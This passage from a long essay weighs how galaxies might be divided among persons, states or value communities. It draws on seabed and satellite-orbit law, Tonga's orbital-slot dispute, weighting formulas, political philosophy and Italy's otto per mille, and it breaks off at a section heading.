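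So far the Authority has had no mining revenue to share. It has issued rules for exploration but has struggled to finish its rules for commercial extraction, and its July 2025 session ended without them. *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space* (Yap, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) reports widespread doubts that the Authority could monitor miners properly, and raises the concern that companies have too much influence over it. An authority for galaxies would have to monitor far larger operations at distances where a message takes millions of years to arrive, so it would need something like a night-watchman AI on site.

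The United States, which never joined the Convention, has started to bypass the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing for the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days, The Metals Company, which holds exploration contracts through Nauru and Tonga, applied through its US subsidiary. In January 2026 the responsible US agency merged the applications for the exploration license and the mining permit into one. Like the space act of 2015, the 1980 law lets companies take minerals but disclaims sovereignty over the place they come from. Article 137 forbids members of the Convention to recognize claims to minerals taken this way, which may make the metal harder to sell but can't physically stop a company from collecting it.

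### Regimes that do give each state a portion

Closer to shore, the Law of the Sea Convention gives each coastal state control of the fish, oil and minerals in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the coast. The Canadian Museum of History's *Outline of UNCLOS* says that the state has "sovereign rights" over these resources but not sovereignty over the water, so other countries' ships can pass through.

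That separation would be worth copying. A state could hold a galaxy's resources and still have no right to stop travelers, which matters if one holder's galaxy lies on the way to another's. The method of division is of no use, however, because it depends on having a coast, and no country is meaningfully closer to Andromeda than any other. Under this method, Kiribati, with about 130,000 people, controls roughly 3.4 million square kilometers of ocean, while Ethiopia, with more than 120 million people and no coast, controls none.

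Satellite positions are a better model. A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it appears fixed in the sky. Satellites too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other, so good positions are scarce. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio, mostly gives priority to whoever files first. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone by the time they could afford a satellite.

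In 1988 governments therefore agreed on a plan that reserves capacity for every country. According to the 2015 version of the rules, the ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15)*, the plan aims to guarantee "for all countries, equitable access" to this orbit in certain frequency bands. Each national allotment consists of an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and a service area that covers the country's territory. A country keeps its allotment even if it isn't ready to launch, and a new member of the ITU can ask for one.

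Population has almost no effect on how many allotments a country gets under the plan. In the table that the ITU (2023) gave its council, India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, have one each. Overseas territories get separate entries, so the United Kingdom has seven. Few countries have used their allotments. In the lower of the plan's two groups of frequency bands, only Bulgaria, France, Israel and Romania had turned any allotment into a registered satellite system by May 2023.

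An unused allotment could also lose its value without anybody taking it away. Other countries can add satellites nearby if the affected country agrees, and for years a government that failed to answer a final reminder within 30 days counted as having agreed. The plan's target is a signal at least 21 decibels, or about 126 times, stronger than the combined interference, but at the worst-placed test point in Malawi's upper-band allotment, the interference had become about eight times stronger than the signal. In its table, the ITU attributes this damage to implicit agreement. A 2023 conference changed the rules, and the ITU now requires explicit consent to any damage beyond a set tolerance.

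A holder of distant galaxies would be in Malawi's position for a very long time. The rule should treat silence as a refusal, particularly for small states with only a few officials to read the notices.

### Who gained from Tonga's orbital positions

Only sovereign states can file for orbital positions with the ITU. In the late 1980s an American entrepreneur, Matt Nilson, saw that a small state could make money from this, and he interested a Tongan princess, Salote Pilolevu Tuita, in the idea. According to the Supreme Court of Tonga's judgment in *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018), a private company, Tongasat, became the kingdom's exclusive agent, with the right to find customers for its positions and keep part of the revenue. The princess owned 80% of the company. The positions came from ordinary first-come filings, not the equal plan of 1988, but the state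 was still the registered holder.

In 2006 Tongasat discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite in one of these positions, at 130° East. After long negotiations, Tonga permanently gave up its priority there, and China paid the kingdom $49.9 million in two installments, in 2008 and 2011. China insisted on calling the money grant aid. Tongasat received the benefit of 93% of it. Tonga has about 100,000 people, so the payment came to around $500 per person, of which the government kept about $35.

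Tongasat had a case, because it had paid for the filings and for officials and negotiators to spend weeks at a time in China, while the government had risked nothing. The prime minister who approved the first split therefore thought the original agreement was unfair to the company. But he had agreed to divide the first payment equally, and New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2019), reported that the government had expected an equal split of the whole. The second installment arrived almost three years after the agency agreement officially ended.

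A public servants' union and the politician 'Akilisi Pohiva sued, and in August 2018 the Supreme Court ruled the payments to Tongasat unlawful. Pohiva was prime minister by then, but Matangi Tonga, a Tongan news site, noted that the kingdom had not yet claimed the money back. A year later the government was pursuing Tongasat, and the court had halted the company's appeal until the company put up security for legal costs.

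The international register correctly named Tonga as the holder throughout, and Tonga's priority was strong enough to make China pay. But what ordinary Tongans got depended on a contract between their government and a princess's company, and then on whether somebody could take both of them to court, which nobody could have done in many autocracies.

### Choosing the weights

A rule for state shares has to specify how much each state gets. The obvious options are equal shares, shares proportional to population, and shares that depend on income or on contribution to the project.

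If income per head were $40,000 in State A, $20,000 in State B and $10,000 in State C, the 1,000 galaxies would divide as follows.

| Weight | State A (60 people) | State B (30) | State C (10) | Galaxies per head in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 5.6, 11.1, 33.3 |
| Population | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Total income | 774 | 194 | 32 | 12.9, 6.5, 3.2 |
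| Population, adjusted for poverty | 375 | 375 | 250 | 6.3, 12.5, 25 |

Equal shares follow the custom of the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Real differences per head would be much larger than those in the example. If the 193 members of the UN divided Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get about 104 million, or around 10,000 galaxies for every person in Tuvalu and one for every 14 people in India. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would support this. States are equal in law because that helps them deal with each other, which doesn't imply that a Tuvaluan has a claim to the cosmos more than 100,000 times as large as an Indian's.

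Weighting by total income gives the most to states that are already rich. Weighting by contribution would have a similar effect, because the countries able to build the probes would mostly be rich. One precedent is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 with ownership in proportion to expected use, which gave the American member about 61%. Forethought notes that the founding agreements were explicitly temporary, and that this helped persuade other countries to join. Members started to renegotiate after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Contribution weights are more defensible when members can revise them, because permanently dividing galaxies according to initial contributions would be fairly close to "seizers keepers".

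The last row of the table favors poorer states. The Seabed Authority's Finance Committee has studied formulas of this general type for sharing future mining revenue. They start from each country's population and adjust it with a weight that rises as income per head falls. In a simple version, a state's share is proportional to

population × (average income ÷ the state's income per head)^η

where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how much the people choosing the formula dislike inequality. With η at 0, income makes no difference and the result is the population row. With η at 1, State A's weight is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. State B's is 30 ÷ 20, also 1.5, and State C's is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. (Average income is the same for everyone, so it cancels out.) The weights add up to 4, which gives A and B 375 galaxies each and C 250.

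A small change in η shifts many galaxies between states. When η is 0.5, the three states get 490, 347 and 163 galaxies. When it is 2, they get 176, 353 and 471, which gives State C's ten people more than an equal split among states would. Negotiators who agreed on the formula would still have to agree on η, so most of the dispute would remain.

The usual argument for such a weight is that an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. That is a good reason to use it for mining royalties, which governments can spend on clinics and schools, but a much weaker reason to use it for galaxies, because even the smallest share in the table, State C's 32 galaxies, would provide for ten people many times over. It is also hard to predict from today's incomes who will be poor by the time anyone can reach a galaxy. Money would help relieve poverty on Earth sooner. The Finance Committee has also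 considered putting seabed revenue into a common fund for shared purposes instead of paying it out to governments, and a division of the endowment could likewise keep part of the total in common.

That leaves population as the most defensible weight. It rests on the claim that people count equally, and it gives each state the same amount per head as an equal division among persons would. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to explain why the galaxies should go to states at all.

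### Who directs a state's share

Giving ten galaxies to a person's government instead of to the person can change how they are used, depending on how the government makes that decision. In the example, each state might let its largest group decide, or it might divide its galaxies in proportion to its residents' values. If every state divided them proportionally, giving states shares by population would produce exactly the same division as giving shares to persons.

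| Holder and decision rule | Values X | Values Y | Values Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, equal shares | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| States by population, largest group decides | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| States equally, largest group decides | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ |
| States equally, each divides in proportion | 378 | 317 | 306 |

When the largest group decides, 43 of the 100 people live in a state whose galaxies all serve values they don't share. Y's total stays at 300 only by coincidence. The 15 people in State A who hold Y lose any say over 150 galaxies, while the 12 in State B gain control of 180 that would otherwise have gone to their neighbors.

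Those 12 are fewer than half of State B's 30 residents. If two of them switched from Y to Z, Z would become the largest group and take all 300 of B's galaxies. Z's total would rise from 100 to 400, and Y's would fall from 300 to zero. If each person held an equal share, the same two switches would move 20 galaxies.

Equal state shares help Z, which has only 20 supporters worldwide, because Z is the largest group in the smallest state. They would not help a minority scattered across several states, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by their defenders, that equal shares protect minorities. If State C's residents had favored X, X would have taken two-thirds of the total and Z nothing.

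### Do resources belong to states at all?

International law is vague about who owns a country's natural resources. A UN resolution of 1962 refers to the permanent sovereignty over them of "peoples and nations", and the two human rights covenants of 1966 give the right to dispose of natural wealth to "all peoples". In practice, governments sign the resource contracts. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether they should, and some of their arguments apply to galaxies better than others do.

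In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz compared natural resources to a lottery, since nobody deserves to be born in a country with oil. He argued that if representatives had to agree on rules for the world without knowing how well endowed their own societies were, they would insist on redistribution, so that no society was too poor in resources to build just institutions and meet its people's basic needs. He started from the premise that each person has an equal claim to the total, and that inequalities must be justified by their effect on the worst off.

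In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls made the common reply that a country's prosperity depends much more on its institutions and culture than on its resources. Japan grew rich with few resources, while Argentina has struggled with plenty. This may be a good reason not to redistribute oil, but it is no reason to give unclaimed galaxies to states. Beitz's argument is stronger for space, because no society lives there, has improved the place or has grown attached to it.

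In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge was willing to leave states in control of resources if they paid for it. His Global Resources Dividend would charge governments a small part of the value of the resources they use or sell, and spend the money on the world's poor. He thought about 1% of the world's income, then roughly $300 billion a year, would be enough. A 1% dividend on galaxies would set aside the value of 10 of the 1,000 for people the states had left out.

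Pogge also objected to what he called the international resource privilege. Anyone who seizes power in a country, by whatever means, can sell its resources, and the rest of the world treats the sale as valid. This rewards coups, and state shares of the cosmos would make the reward far larger. Whoever seized power in State C would gain the use of 100 galaxies, perhaps forever, unless the rule suspended a state's share when its government was illegally overthrown.

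Leif Wenar built on this criticism in *Blood Oil* (2016), arguing that a country's resources belong to its people and that a government may sell them only if the people can find out about the deal, object without fear and stop it. Otherwise, he argued, the buyer is receiving stolen goods. Tonga would have passed part of this test, because its citizens found out and could go to court, but they won only after the money was gone.

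Wenar assumes that a people owns what lies under its own land, which doesn't cover uninhabited places such as Andromeda. So his theory explains how a state should hold a share, but not why it should have one. It implies that the people of the country should hold the share and the government should only administer it. A drafter could write that into the rule by requiring public accounts, a vote before any large transfer and a court in which any resident can sue.

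In *On Global Justice* (2012), Mathias Risse argued that humanity owns the Earth in common, because nobody made its resources and everybody needs them to live. He concluded that people don't have a right to equal portions, but that any system of states and property must leave everyone able to meet their basic needs. This requirement does little to settle how galaxies should be divided, because nobody needs a distant one to survive. Almost any division could satisfy it, since the output of a single star would meet the basic needs of vastly more people than are alive today.

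None of these philosophers gives states an original title to anything in space. Under their arguments, states could at best look after resources for somebody else, so the case for states as holders has to be practical.

### What states are good for

The practical case for giving shares to states is strong. States already exist and can sign a treaty, and most have courts, registers and officials. A list of 193 holders is far easier to draw up than a list of 8 billion people, many of whom have no official identification. Governments would probably have to compile the longer list anyway. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for their citizens' activities in space, so they would have to supervise those activities whoever held the shares.

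Giving shares to states also provides for later generations better than giving them to persons. If State A's population doubles, its 600 galaxies come to five per head instead of ten, but the new people are citizens from birth, with the same claim on the state as everyone else. They don't depend on what their parents saved, and other states lose nothing. A state could also admit digital minds as citizens, if people came to think they deserved citizenship. And it can tax its residents to pay for goods they all want, rather than having to get millions of separate owners to contribute.

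Long-term planning is a weaker point for states. 80,000 Hours notes that any particular nation is less likely than humanity to survive to a given date, so nations have reason to discount distant benefits more steeply than humanity should. The charity sees this as hopeful for negotiations, because governments may be generous with things they hardly expect to use. It becomes a drawback once they hold the shares. A government facing an election or a debt crisis might sell a galaxy for very little. Some people would do the same on Inheritance Day, but a government would be selling on behalf of all its citizens at once. Making part of each state's share inalienable would limit the damage.

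States also break up, so the rule needs a clause on succession. When Yugoslavia collapsed in the early 1990s, its successors took about a decade to agree on how to divide its property. One group of financial assets went 38% to what remained of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), 23% to Croatia, 16% to Slovenia, 15.5% to Bosnia and Herzegovina and 7.5% to Macedonia. If the rule specified in advance that a state's share is divided among its successors by number of residents, they would not have to negotiate the split during a war.

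Some people have no state to hold a share for them. The UN refugee agency counts more than 4 million stateless people and believes the true number is much higher. Taiwan has about 23 million people and a capable government but is not a UN member. If shares went to UN members according to population, China would presumably claim the galaxies for Taiwan's people, more than 57 million at 2.5 galaxies each.

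## Shares for communities formed around shared values

A value community is defined by shared aims, so it could be a church, a wilderness movement or a society of utilitarians. People without a state could join on the same terms as everyone else. In the running example, the 15 holders of Y in State A would share a community with the 12 in State B and the three in State C, so State A's majority would have no say over their galaxies.

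As with states, somebody has to choose the weights.

| Weight | X (50 people) | Y (30) | Z (20) | Galaxies per head in X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per community | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 6.7, 11.1, 16.7 |
| Membership | 500 | 300 | 200 | 10, 10, 10 |

Giving each community an equal share may appeal to people who think a view's popularity isn't evidence that it's true. But the size of each share then depends on how views are divided into communities, and people can gain by inventing new ones. Making shares proportional to membership mostly avoids these problems. It also gives each community the same total its members would hold as individuals, so the case for giving shares to communities depends on what a group can do with 300 galaxies that 30 people with ten each can't.

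### Who belongs to which community

A rule could ask people to declare a community, count the people whom recognized bodies enrol, or infer groups from idealized values. These methods can give very different results for the same 100 people. Suppose 30 of them never declare anything. Suppose also that only X and Y have recognized organizations, which count everyone whose parents enrolled them at birth. If the rule divides all 1,000 galaxies in proportion to the members it finds, the totals might be:

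| Method | Members of X, Y and Z | In no community | Galaxies for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 40, 20, 10 | 30 | 571, 286, 143 |
| Enrolment by recognized bodies | 60, 25, 0 | 15 | 706, 294, 0 |
| Inference, if it works perfectly | 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 500, 300, 200 |

In his 1860 article "Panarchy", the Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed that every district have an office where people would declare the form of government they wanted. A monarchist and a republican could live on the same street under different governments, and either could switch by having the office move their file from one register to another.

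The Habsburg empire contained many nationalities who lived among each other, so no set of borders could give each its own territory. Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner in *State and Nation* (1899) and Otto Bauer in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907), wanted the law to treat nationality much as it treated religion. Adults would declare their nation, wherever they lived. Each nation would become a public corporation that taxed its members and ran their schools and cultural institutions, while territorial governments handled what neighbors have to share, such as roads. A rule for galaxies could divide responsibilities the same way, with communities deciding what to do with their galaxies and a common authority keeping the peace.

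Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, tried a limited version in 1905, when it put Czech and German voters on separate registers that elected separate representatives. Many Moravians spoke both languages and had no strong national identity. When activists challenged someone's declared nationality, officials looked for outward signs, such as the language the family spoke, and could overrule the declaration. Something similar could easily happen to value communities, because once larger groups get more resources, each group has a reason to dispute the others' members.

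Enrolment by recognized bodies is easier to check because membership lists often already exist. The German state collects church tax, usually 8% or 9% of a person's income tax, from registered members, most of whom joined through infant baptism. Members can stop paying by formally leaving, and more than 500,000 people left the Catholic Church this way in 2022. These lists reflect upbringing and inertia as well as belief. Using them also gives an advantage to values that already have an organization, and whoever recognizes the organizations decides which values count.

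A very capable AI system might infer communities by working out what each person would want after long reflection, then grouping people whose answers match. In *Better Futures* (2025), a Forethought series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that these groups would be stable. Unless there are objective moral facts for people to discover, the result depends on how much weight each person gives to their first intuitions, which arguments persuade them and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. That disagreement could affect nearly everything they do with their galaxies. The system might find anywhere from a few communities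 to billions, depending on how closely it requires people's answers to match.

People may also fail to recognize their own idealized values. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay about dividing the cosmos among different kinds of values, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a vastly enhanced version of Carlsmith recommends a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, admits that he can't explain its appeal, and insists that choosing happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If an AI assigned an ordinary person to the mirrored-machine community, that person would have no way to check the assignment. It seems safer to assign people to communities based on their own declarations, with the AI only advising them.

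### Overlaps, non-joiners and leaders

Most people hold several values. Somebody can be both a Catholic and a conservationist, and *Stratified Utopia* begins with an author who wants to enjoy weekend parties and also to maximize total wellbeing. Counting such people fully in each community gives them extra weight. Suppose ten holders of Y also join X. There are now 110 memberships, worth 9.1 galaxies each, so each joiner accounts for 18.2 galaxies and each other person for 9.1. Allowing only one membership prevents this but forces people to deny part of what they care about. A better method is to give everyone ten points, one for each galaxy, and let them divide the points as they like. The Catholic conservationist might give six to the church and four to the wilderness.

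The rule also has to provide for people who join no community, whether they are undecided or dislike every group on offer. In the table above, the 30 people who never declared anything lost 300 galaxies to those who did. A drafter could put those galaxies into a common pool, but then people who value their independence would lose control of their share for no good reason. The fairest default is for non-joiners to hold their own ten galaxies each and keep the option of joining later. Value communities would then be an optional addition to a system of individual shares.

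If shares are allotted per person, a minimum size for communities mainly saves administrative effort. Estonia's 1925 law on cultural autonomy let any minority of at least 3,000 people set up a register, elect a council and tax its members to pay for schools, and the Germans and Jews both did so. In their discussion of moral trade, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, as the smallest minority worth considering. At 2.5 galaxies per person, even a group that small would hold 20,000. If each community got an equal share instead, the minimum would determine which communities received a large number of galaxies. In the example, a threshold of 25 people would exclude Z and move its 333⅓ galaxies to X and Y.

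Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. An elected council suits a national minority, but many religious bodies have never elected their leaders, and a set of ideas such as utilitarianism has no leaders. The rule could let each community choose its own constitution but require a vote of members before any permanent decision, such as giving galaxies away, so that leaders don't become the real holders. Some communities would object that their doctrine doesn't permit votes, but they would have to either accept the requirement for their galaxies or leave the galaxies in their members' names.

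### Nozick, Kukathas and the Archipelago

Several writers have described worlds made up of voluntary communities. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked what kind of society would be best for people as different as Wittgenstein and Frank Sinatra. In his opening thought experiment, you can create any world, including its people, by imagining it, but the people you create can do the same. If you treat them badly, they will imagine a similar world without you and move there. A world is stable only when nobody in it would rather live in another. Nozick concluded that nobody in a stable world can take more from the others than they gain from that person's presence, because they would otherwise be better off leaving.

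Nozick argued that the closest real equivalent to his thought experiment is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and nobody can impose a utopia on others. A community inside it can be strict, communist or deeply religious. A minimal state protects the framework and people's freedom to leave. He acknowledged that reality falls short of the thought experiment, because real communities get in each other's way, people have trouble finding out what life is like elsewhere, and some communities may keep their children ignorant of the alternatives.

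Spreading into space would reduce crowding but make moving between communities much harder. A traveler to most reachable galaxies could never come home, and trips between even the closer ones would take millions of years. Competition for members could discipline communities while everybody lives near Earth, but it would do little for people born in a distant galaxy.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas described a good society as a set of separate jurisdictions, some of them illiberal, that tolerate each other. In his view, a group's authority depends entirely on its members' willingness to go along with it, so their freedom to leave is essential. Critics dispute whether that freedom is enough. In a 1992 article, Kukathas had argued that cultural groups should have no special rights, because groups form, change and dissolve, partly in response to the legal benefits available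 to them.

Kukathas and Nozick are difficult to cite in support of community shares, because both begin with individuals who associate and bring their property with them. Neither gives a community an original title to anything. A permanent share in a group's name would also let its leaders keep the galaxies after their followers had left.

Scott Alexander's essay "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014) is closer to the problem of sharing space, because its land is new. Wizards raise a large number of empty islands from the sea, and anyone with a vision of the good society can take one and recruit settlers. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting each other, and makes sure that children learn about the other islands and that anyone can leave. Since there is always another island, Alexander doesn't need a rule for how much land each group gets. The cosmic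 endowment is enormous but finite, and some groups would want all of it, so anyone drafting a plan to share it would need such a rule.

### What groups can trade

The main argument for dividing the cosmos among value communities is that they may want different things from it. In that case, a good division can give several of them almost everything they want.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a society in which most people want a recognizable utopia, with good lives and no poverty, while a smaller group are total utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. Each side would get nearly the best future it can imagine, though the utilitarians would have billions of times as much space. Groups might also differ in whether they care about beautiful regions or habitable planets, how soon they want their resources,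 and how they feel about risks that nobody can remove, such as finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Sometimes two groups can share resources. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

*Stratified Utopia* extends the idea to the whole cosmos, which it describes as a series of shells around Earth. "Mundane" values, such as raising a family or winning the admiration of friends, need limited space close to home. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, are better satisfied the more resources are available, wherever those resources are. The innermost shell is Earth without extreme poverty or factory farms. Further out are people who live for centuries, then simulated worlds, then minds no longer human.

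A small calculation in the essay shows why bargaining might lead there. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of distant resources. The two sides score outcomes as follows:

mundane = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

exotic = *x* + 100*y*

If the two sides split everything in half, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. The Nash bargaining solution is a standard prediction of what reasonable bargainers would agree on. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement point, which here is the even split. Under the second deal each side gains 49.5, so the product is about 2,450. If any nearby resources moved to the exotic side, the mundane side would lose 100 times what the exotic side gained, and the product would fall.

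The result depends on each side valuing its favorite resources 100 times as much as the other kind. The same logic applies in the running example, where tastes are less extreme. Suppose again that 200 of the 1,000 galaxies are close to Earth and 800 are remote, and that every community gets a proportional mix. Z starts with 40 close galaxies and 160 remote ones. It wants 60 close galaxies and has no use for any others. X wants as many galaxies as possible and doesn't care where they are.

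| | Z | X |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 40 close, 160 remote | 100 close, 400 remote |
| After the trade | 60 close | 80 close, 560 remote |

Z gives X all its remote galaxies for 20 close ones and has everything it wants, while X's total rises from 500 to 640. Z could have offered fewer, since X would gain by receiving at least 21 remote galaxies for its 20 close ones. If Y also wants as many galaxies as possible, Z can make X and Y compete for the trade.

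But X and Y have nothing to trade with each other, because one loses every galaxy the other gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the main limit on moral trade. People who want ever more resources for their values, with no discount for distance or delay, will seldom gain much from a deal unless they can share the same resources. Superficial similarity may not help, since two people who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

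Such views could also become much more common. Extremely rich people may turn to the desires that are hardest to satisfy, and AI advisers may persuade others to care about distant places. That is a reason to bargain early, while many people would still be content with a good life near home. But this is uncomfortable, because those people might later regret having traded away so much. *Stratified Utopia* recognizes that people with mundane values might want distant resources after reflection. Its author gives something like the full picture only about a 5% chance. The least likely of the four conditions is that the division would last, which the author puts at 30%.

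Some values conflict however much space there is. One reader of the essay objected that if one person sees wild nature as a hell of suffering and another sees a fully managed environment as torture, no division of territory will satisfy both. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, and so would care more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This reply works if they would accept wild animals on Earth in exchange for control elsewhere, but not if they regard any such suffering as intolerable. The author conceded that sacred places are a harder case. Some people want a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where others want to keep the Al-Aqsa Mosque, and territory in another galaxy would satisfy neither group.

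Value communities could also use threats to take shares from one another. For example, a group that cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care hands over its galaxies. If people carry out such threats with even 1% of all resources, and the harm counts 100 times as heavily as an equal quantity of good, the future as a whole is worse than nothing. A public register of value communities could make extortion easier, because it would show what each group most wants to prevent. Any rule that names communities as holders therefore needs a ban on such threats and someone able to enforce it, though MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether any legal system could reliably identify them.

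### Would persons make the same trades?

The deal between X and Z doesn't require communities to hold the shares. Each of Z's 20 people could start with two close galaxies and eight remote ones, then trade the eight for one close galaxy belonging to someone in X. The totals would be the same. People with tradable shares can also change their minds without asking anyone to revise the register.

Communities have an advantage over individuals when bargaining is difficult, because fewer parties have to negotiate. Three communities form three possible pairs of trading partners, while 100 people form 4,950. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI negotiators to make bargaining very easy by the time anyone is dividing galaxies. If they are right, this advantage will mostly disappear.

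The remaining advantage of community shares is that they make it easier to provide things a group wants in common. Suppose Z wants its 60 close galaxies as a single nature reserve, which every member would value whether or not they contributed to it. A community that already holds the galaxies can create the reserve, whereas 20 separate owners would each be tempted to let the others contribute. If transfers were allowed, individuals could get around this with a conditional contract, in which each person pledges part of their share on the condition that enough others do too.

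Holding shares as a community also prevents members from selling their part in a bad year, much as tribal ownership protected land before allotment. But fixed shares become a problem when members' values change. Suppose community Y has 30 members and 300 galaxies, and community Z has 20 members and 200 galaxies. If half of Y's members come to share Z's values and the galaxies aren't reallocated, Y's leaders will hold 300 galaxies for 15 people, and Z's leaders will hold 200 for 35.

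### Italy's otto per mille

Italy has combined declaration with official recognition since 1990. Under the *otto per mille* ("eight per thousand"), taxpayers help decide where 0.8% of the country's personal income tax goes. They can sign for the Catholic Church, for one of several other religious bodies or for the state, which is supposed to spend its part on purposes such as disaster relief and school buildings. Taxpayers owe the same amount whether or not they sign.

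The tax form from Italy's revenue agency (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2022) lets a taxpayer sign for only one recipient. If a taxpayer signs for none, the system divides the unassigned money in proportion to the choices of those who did sign. As the law professor Jlia Pasquali Cerioli (2025) points out in *Note critiche sull'Otto per mille oggi*, every signature has equal weight, so a rich taxpayer directs no more money than a poor one. In this respect the scheme is closer to equal shares per person than to shares in proportion to wealth.

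A parliamentary briefing, Senato della Repubblica's *Ripartizione della quota dell'otto per mille dell'IRPEF per il 2024* (2025), gives the results for 2024. Only 40.7% of taxpayers, or 16.8 million out of 41.2 million, made a valid choice. These are some of the recipients:

| Recipient | Share of choices | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | 70.37% | €911 million |
| State | 24.00% | €340 million before cuts |
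| Waldensian and Methodist churches | 2.87% | €40.4 million |
| Italian Buddhist Union | 0.99% | €14.0 million |
| Assemblies of God | 0.24% | €1.4 million |
| Orthodox Archdiocese | 0.23% | €3.3 million |

The last two rows show how much the default matters. The Assemblies of God received slightly more signatures than the Orthodox Archdiocese but less than half as much money, because they declined their share of the non-choosers' tax. That share went to the state. Accepting it multiplies a body's income by about two and a half.

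The Catholic Church, the largest recipient, gains most from this in absolute terms. For the 2025 distribution, *Rendiconto 2025* (2026), a report by the Italian bishops' conference (CEI), counts 11.6 million signatures for the Church. That is 69.5% of the people who chose, but only 28% of all taxpayers. The Church received about €1 billion out of €1.476 billion, and roughly €600 million of that came from money that non-choosers had left unassigned. The rule would equally favor any other group whose supporters were more likely to sign.

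Several small Italian churches objected to taking money from people who hadn't chosen them. According to Anna Gianfreda's *Il sistema di finanziamento delle confessioni religiose con intesa in action* (2026), the Adventists changed their position in 1996, the Waldensians in 2009 and the Baptists in 2012. In 2026 the Italian parliament was considering bills to let the Assemblies of God and the Apostolic Church accept it too. Declining the money had come to mean giving up more as fewer taxpayers made a choice and more bodies joined the scheme. Communities with scruples about taking unclaimed galaxies would probably face the same pressure, since whatever they refused would increase their rivals' shares.

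Pasquali Cerioli argues that the default violates freedom of conscience, because it makes people support religions they may reject. Its designers modeled it on elections, where those who vote decide for those who stay home. She replies that the Italian constitution calls voting a civic duty, whereas supporting a religion is a free choice, and people who don't choose may find that none of the options suits them. She would at least reserve their money for social purposes. Galaxies allow an even simpler remedy, because people who join no community can keep their own.

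The list of options is also political. A religious body can take part only if parliament has approved its accord with the state. In 2016, in a case brought by a union of atheists and agnostics, the Constitutional Court ruled that courts can't review a government's refusal to negotiate an accord. Organized non-believers are still not on the list, and neither are Muslims, although Islam is one of the largest minority religions in Italy. The bodies on the list can add to their advantage by paying for advertising that attracts more signatures. A rule for galaxies should admit any community that meets a published standard, and let those refused appeal to a court.

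Even a signature for an admitted recipient doesn't guarantee that the money goes where the signer wanted. In 2024 the state was due €340 million but made only about €202 million available for the listed purposes, because earlier laws had diverted the rest to uses such as firefighting aircraft and general savings. The Catholic bishops decide how to divide the Church's part, and people who sign for the Church have no vote on its budget, although those who sign for the state can pick a purpose, such as schools. For 2026 the bishops assigned €408 million to worship and pastoral work, €394 million to the clergy and €285 million to charity, according to CEI's *La ripartizione e assegnazione delle somme derivanti dall'otto per mille dell'IRPEF* (2026).

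But they can sign for a different body the following year, and they don't have to be members of the one they choose. The Waldensian and Methodist churches have only tens of thousands of members in Italy but received about 480,000 signatures in the 2024 distribution. They have promised to spend the money on social, humanitarian and cultural work and none on worship, which probably explains much of their appeal. Many signers are apparently choosing an administrator they trust more than declaring a faith, so their signatures would be a poor guide to their idealized values.

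These yearly choices have moved a great deal of money. The Catholic Church's share of them fell from 89.8% on tax returns for 2004 incomes to 66.2% on those for 2023. If Italy had divided the money permanently using the earlier figures, the Church would have kept almost nine-tenths of it forever, even though its support fell to two-thirds in less than two decades. Galaxies will probably stay unsettled for much longer than that, and until settlement begins, a community's share can very easily be adjusted to match its current membership.

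## Leaving a group and dissenting within it

A member who dislikes how her group uses its galaxies can argue, put up with it or leave. How much leaving helps her depends mostly on whether she can take her share with her.

| Who holds the shares | How a dissenter leaves | What she takes unless the rule provides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Withdraws from a pool she joined | Her ten galaxies, if the pooling contract allows it |
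| States | Emigrates | Nothing |
| States | Secedes along with her region | Whatever the two governments agree on |
| Communities | Resigns | Nothing |

Even people who hold personal shares may be unable to withdraw them after joining a pool. A pool might accept only permanent transfers, because a project lasting a million years needs partners who won't drop out. To let people take their shares with them when they leave, a drafter has to limit how long a pooling contract can bind them.

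### One leaver, with and without ten galaxies

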